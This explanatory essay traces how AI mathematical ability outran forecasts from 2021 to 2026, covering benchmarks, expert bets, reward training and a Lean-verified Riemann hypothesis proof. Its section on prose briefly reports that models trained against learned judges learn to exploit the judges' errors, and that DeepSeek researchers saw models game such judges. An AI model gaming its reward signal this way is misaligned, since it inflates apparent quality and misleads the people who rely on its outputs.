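In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind MATH, commissioned forecasts of the record score on several benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting site Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The benchmarks included MATH and MMLU. MMLU's multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, but only a few hundred questions are mathematical, so it mainly tests knowledge and reading.

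The record on the MATH dataset stood at 6.9 percent. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022, then 21, 31 and 52 percent in the next three years. Steinhardt found the 52 percent forecast surprisingly high. When his group released the dataset, at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do.

On 30 June 2022, the record on MATH was 50.3 percent. Forecasters had expected it to rise about 6 points in the first year, but it rose 43, almost to the level predicted for 2025. On MMLU, they had expected 57.1 percent, and the record was 67.5. Both results were above the forecasters' 90 percent ranges, but the miss in mathematics was much larger. A low score has more room to rise, so the odds of a correct answer make a fairer comparison. The odds were seven times as high as forecast on MATH and 1.6 times as high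 on MMLU.

The timing exaggerates how wrong the forecasters were about that date. The record came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared on the day the question closed. Steinhardt (2023) says in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that Minerva raised the record from 7 to 50 percent. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too high. The later forecasts would still have been too low, because the record in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, more than three times the predicted 21.

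Better-paid forecasters were also surprised. Steinhardt had paid a respected group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record for 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had thought models would probably still be below 50 percent in 2026. In a separate tournament in 2022, generalist forecasters with strong track records at first gave only a 5 percent chance that the MATH record would exceed 55 percent in 2024. They had overlooked the Minerva result and later raised their estimates.

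After that, forecasters no longer underestimated progress in mathematics so badly, at least in forecasts one year ahead. In mid-2022, the Hypermind group forecast a range for MATH in 2023 that included the actual result, but the MMLU record of 86.4 percent was far above the group's range for that test. Steinhardt's own forecast was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. By 2025, the best models scored over 97 percent on a selection of 500 MATH problems.

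Forecasters did well on a much harder test that year. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems with answers a program can check. The result was 40.7 percent. But these forecasters were predicting only one year ahead, and some of the gain had already happened when OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2 to 24 percent.

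### A gold medal by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems that require full proofs, and contestants often leave some unsolved. In a discussion in late 2021, Christiano put the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 4 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

Christiano extrapolated from the results of early theorem-proving models. He thought researchers could make quick gains, because nobody had spent much on the problem and a budget of $1 million could grow to $1 billion. But his median guess was that in five years, automated systems would solve only 10 percent of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one easily automated kind of inequality. A gold medal normally required solving five of the six olympiad problems, and difficulty rises steeply from one to the next.

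Yudkowsky doubted that the trend could rule out a sudden advance. He thought theorem provers were missing an idea, as Go programs had been before researchers combined neural networks with tree search, and that somebody might already have published the missing idea. He also thought people could seldom predict, more than two years ahead, what AI would be unable to do. He recalled asking a group of AI experts to name the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done within two years. Only one answered, naming a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and models passed it the year after the two years were up.

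Christiano then read ten past olympiads and found that four problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He thought a very impressive prover would probably fail in four of the ten years, might succeed with difficulty in another four, and would have a reasonable chance in the remaining two. He raised his estimate to 8 percent. He kept his estimate at 4 percent for the stricter event that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

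Forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar challenge about an 8 percent chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Their question also required the developer to make the system public before the contest. Yudkowsky did not want to bet on that condition, since a company might keep a winning system private.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. This favours Yudkowsky's 16 percent forecast over Christiano's revised one by a factor of two, and over Christiano's original 4 percent by a factor of four, though Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem held up. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. Google DeepMind's system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but it failed on problem 3, which counted as the hardest that year under the rule Christiano had set in advance.

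### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group when AI would be able to do specific tasks. They surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to. The table gives the dates by which the typical respondent thought each task had a 50 percent chance of being feasible. In the 2023 survey, that date was at most ten years away for all but four of the 39 tasks, and two of those four were mathematical.

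| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent speaker with no training in translation | 2024 | 2033 or earlier | Reached for major languages by 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | 2033 or earlier | Reached |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | 2033 or earlier | Not yet shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for undergraduates | 2050 | 2033 or earlier | Reached in 2025 |
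| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals, routinely and unaided | 2059 | 2045 | Not clearly reached |
| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | not asked | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026, with a mathematician guiding the model |

The dates researchers gave in 2016 were close for everyday language tasks but decades too late for the Putnam. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's report came 25 years before the 2016 median. Mowshowitz reports that the Lean community has verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a model produced with a mathematician's guidance. The proof came 24 years before the 2023 survey's median for such problems.

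Proving publishable theorems is a harder task to judge, because the system must also choose the theorems and succeed routinely. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a similar difficulty in judging its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed clearly wrong after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, but the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

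The tasks in the table differ in how hard they are for people, so it doesn't show that researchers simply thought mathematics was harder than language. An ordinary teenager can write a history essay, while many mathematics students who enter the Putnam score close to zero. Writing a bestseller is a better comparison, since very few people could do that or do well on the Putnam, and in 2016 the researchers' forecasts for the two were only a year apart. They apparently expected machines to take about as long to equal the best young mathematicians as to equal a successful novelist. Machines have done the mathematics first, and the evidence on novels still consists mostly of excerpts no longer than a page or two.

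## Why did mathematical ability rise so fast after 2021?

The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.9 percent in 2021 to over 97 percent (on a selection of the problems) in 2025. Increasing model size alone contributed little. In 2022, Google's PaLM, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, solved only 8.8 percent of the problems. Scores rose mostly because developers trained models on more mathematics, rewarded them for correct answers and let them write much more before answering.

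### Mathematical text and written-out steps

Minerva, the model that raised the record to 50.3 percent, was PaLM with extra training. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained three sizes of PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. They kept the formulas intact when cleaning the web pages, so the training text included expressions such as E = mc² as well as the words around them.

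Each prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and the models followed these examples by writing out their own working. One problem was to find where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. Minerva, which had no calculator or other tool, wrote that the slope was 4, set up y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10 and answered −10.

Writing out the steps helps because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, the whole solution must fit into the calculation for the first token of the answer. Once it has written y = 4x − 10, it can read that line back and only has to set x to zero.

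The researchers also had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and the others 256 times, then took each model's most common answer.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM, which was more than 60 times its size. Extra training on 26 billion tokens, about 3 percent as many as PaLM had already been trained on, nearly quadrupled the largest model's score. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed that score with over 24 orders of magnitude fewer parameters.

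Taking the most common answer works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. If a model finds the right answer in 30 percent of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 5 percent of the time, the right answer will nearly always be the most common among 64 attempts. But if it gives the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, that answer will usually be the most common instead.

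### Rewards for correct answers

Minerva learned by imitating solutions that people had written. From 2024, developers trained "reasoning" models on the models' own attempts instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers suspected that imitation limited models, because a model that copies people's solutions never tries methods that people don't use. To make R1-Zero, they took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it by reward alone, without showing it any worked solutions.

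With the line problem as an example, one round of this training goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares the final answer of each solution with −10 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. (There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, which this example ignores.)
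3. The program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group, A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in solutions with a positive A become slightly more likely, and those in solutions with a negative A slightly less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions end in −10, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its A is 3.87, so rare successes have the most influence. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem.

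The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. A model that solves a given problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16 percent, and nearly all the training on that problem would be wasted.

DeepSeek repeated the procedure for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and multiple attempts per question, for a total of more than five million attempts. People supplied the questions and correct answers, but nobody had to read the solutions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average for human participants. The scarcity of mathematical writing therefore mattered much less, because a model can produce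 as many attempts as its developer can afford to run.

One weakness of this method is that the program marks only the final answer, so if a solution contains two errors that cancel out, the training reinforces both.

### Longer reasoning

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had told the model to write more. Longer responses often included checks and second approaches, which led to correct answers more often, so the rewards made them more common. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in the model's reasoning, typically just before it went back over an earlier step. After 8,200 rounds of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to about 65,000 tokens, and both response length and scores jumped.

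Noticing and repairing errors reduces the damage that a single mistake can do. A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each of 70 steps gets the whole solution right 49 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, that rises to 70 percent, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 93 percent.

A developer can also use more computation to improve a finished model's accuracy, by running it several times on each problem and taking the most common answer. This raised R1-Zero's AIME score further, from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. The method requires no further training but uses many more tokens.

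### Proofs that a program can check

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key. Lewkowycz and colleagues show one that Minerva wrote for a Polish school exam question, which asks students to show that (a² + b²)/2 is greater than ((a + b)/2)² whenever a and b are different. Minerva correctly reduced this to a² + b² > 2ab, then wrote that this was true because the square of a real number is positive. But the square of zero is zero, so the last step works only because a and b are different, which makes (a − b)² positive. A teacher might forgive this slip, but a similar one in a longer proof could hide a real gap.

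Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, accepts the step above only if the proof includes the fact that a and b are different. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how strange the argument is. A developer can therefore train a model by rewarding it for a whole valid argument, not just for its last line.

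Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* presents the two systems used on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, was trained by reinforcement learning, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages by hand, and the computation took two to three days, while students get four and a half hours for each of the two papers.

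### The 2025 olympiad

A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's language model Gemini worked in ordinary English instead of a formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the official problems and wrote its proofs within the competition's 4.5-hour time limit. It solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, which about 8 percent of human contestants win.

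The olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. Its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found the proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The coordinators confirmed only that the proofs were complete and correct, and did not examine the model or how the company had run it.

The model worked on several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. It also had more help than a contestant gets. Google DeepMind had trained it with reinforcement learning on proofs and other multi-step problems, given it access to a collection of good solutions to other problems, and put general tips for olympiad problems in its instructions.

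OpenAI had announced its own result two days earlier. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, its model also scored 35 points and solved the same five problems.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, an AI system got full marks for the first time. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points with dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its series. A Huawei system also got full marks, according to *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026).

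### The Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a good student can find them in an afternoon. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis limits the error in the estimate for primes below x to about (√x ln x)/(8π), which is 550 at one million.

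On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Mowshowitz notes that a week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. AI had already settled other well-known problems that year, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

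The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the following day. The reference was the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement earlier, which mattered because a proof assistant can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the result. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

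The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. He found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It also passed Rubinstein's checks.

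### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge had planned to attempt the problem since he was a student and had studied any tools that might help. His approach started from a version of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof of that version, by Stepanov, uses repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if one has a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. The test for a repeated zero uses differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

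In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he combined two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and then steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude proposed a long chain of theta lifts, operations from an advanced part of number theory, in which each lift serves the same function as one repetition of a zero. Alpöge had little command of that area and released the proof before he had mastered its mathematics. He said he would do his best to understand and explain it.

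The human supplied the problem, the analogy and the direction, and the model supplied much of the technical argument. They also drew on other people's work. The timeline that Alpöge published starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October on Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November. Nobody knows whether Claude could have found the proof with a less expert partner. The problem may also have been within reach of a person working alone, since Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a different, 940-page proof without AI, though by his own account it was far from ready.

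### Why the same training does less for prose

The Lean community established in one day that the proof was right. Explaining it so that mathematicians can follow it is much slower, and no program can certify that an explanation is clear, well organised or suited to its readers. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduced the proof to thirteen numbered hypotheses but did not yet prove them.

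The same is true of essays, letters and conversations. A program can count the words in a summary or check that a quotation appears in the source, but it can't determine whether the summary left out the main point. Taking the most common answer doesn't work either, because 64 attempts at an essay produce 64 different essays, none of which is more common than the others.

Developers therefore use learned judges, like the model that predicted people's rankings for InstructGPT. But a learned judge only approximates human readers, and the model being trained learns to exploit its errors. If the judge's errors vary as much as the real quality of the responses, only about half of the top-ranked response's apparent advantage is real. Training makes this worse because some errors are systematic. If a judge slightly overrates confident endings, for example, the model will soon add one to every response.

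DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned judges for mathematics and code because they had seen models game such judges in long training runs. For R1, the version meant for general use, they had to use them for open-ended questions. They trained a judge of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of the company's models had compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled in case it favoured whichever response came first. The researchers kept the preferred and rejected responses about the same length overall so that the judge would not learn to reward length. They used learned judges only in the last 400 rounds of training, because longer use could lead the model to game them, whereas R1-Zero had trained on checkable answers for 10,400 rounds.

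R1-Zero's mathematical training did little for its prose. It was weak at writing and at answering general questions, its reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response. The researchers corrected this in R1 with examples of readable reasoning, further training on writing and other tasks, and a reward for staying in one language, though the language reward slightly lowered R1's scores. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that rewards for correct answers were not enough to make a good writer. R1-Zero's poor prose isn't evidence that training on mathematics damages writing, because the model had skipped the usual training on instructions and good responses, and a model without that training writes poorly anyway.

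Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. They have begun to test agents on long, messy projects. In the first results, leading agents tried to carry out AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is early evidence from one demanding kind of work, and most people who write for a living could not produce an acceptable research paper either. AI has improved quickly at other open-ended work, as the Remote Labor Index shows. The gap could still be growing if AI has improved faster on checkable tasks, but the two kinds of test have no common scale.

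People who disagree about how dangerous AI is tend to draw much the same line between what it will do well and what it will struggle with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

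### Did the mathematics depend on language?

Language models did the mathematics, so it would be misleading to treat mathematics and language as rivals. Minerva, R1-Zero and the Gemini model of 2025 all reasoned in text. Claude, the same general model that people use to write letters, found much of the Riemann proof, and Lean checked its argument. One could therefore read the results in mathematics as a success for language ability in a subject where success is easy to see.

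Minerva provides some support for this. Its largest version trained on 26 billion tokens of extra text and its smallest on 164 billion, yet the largest scored more than twice as high. Much of its ability evidently came from its general training, although its size would also have helped it learn from the new text. R1-Zero's training by reward also depended on earlier training on text, because the model had to solve some problems before it could earn any rewards. The change in Google DeepMind's olympiad entries is further evidence. The 2024 system needed people to translate the problems, while its replacement could read them, reason about them and write proofs that human graders found easy to follow.

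But general language ability was not enough to make a model good at mathematics. GPT-3 wrote convincing news articles, but both it and PaLM solved fewer than one in ten MATH problems. They needed a kind of training they had not received. Strong mathematics doesn't require good prose either, since R1-Zero solved most of the AIME problems with written reasoning that people found hard to read. Solving such problems seems to have depended on reading the problem and keeping track of a long argument in words, which is only part of what people mean by human-level language.
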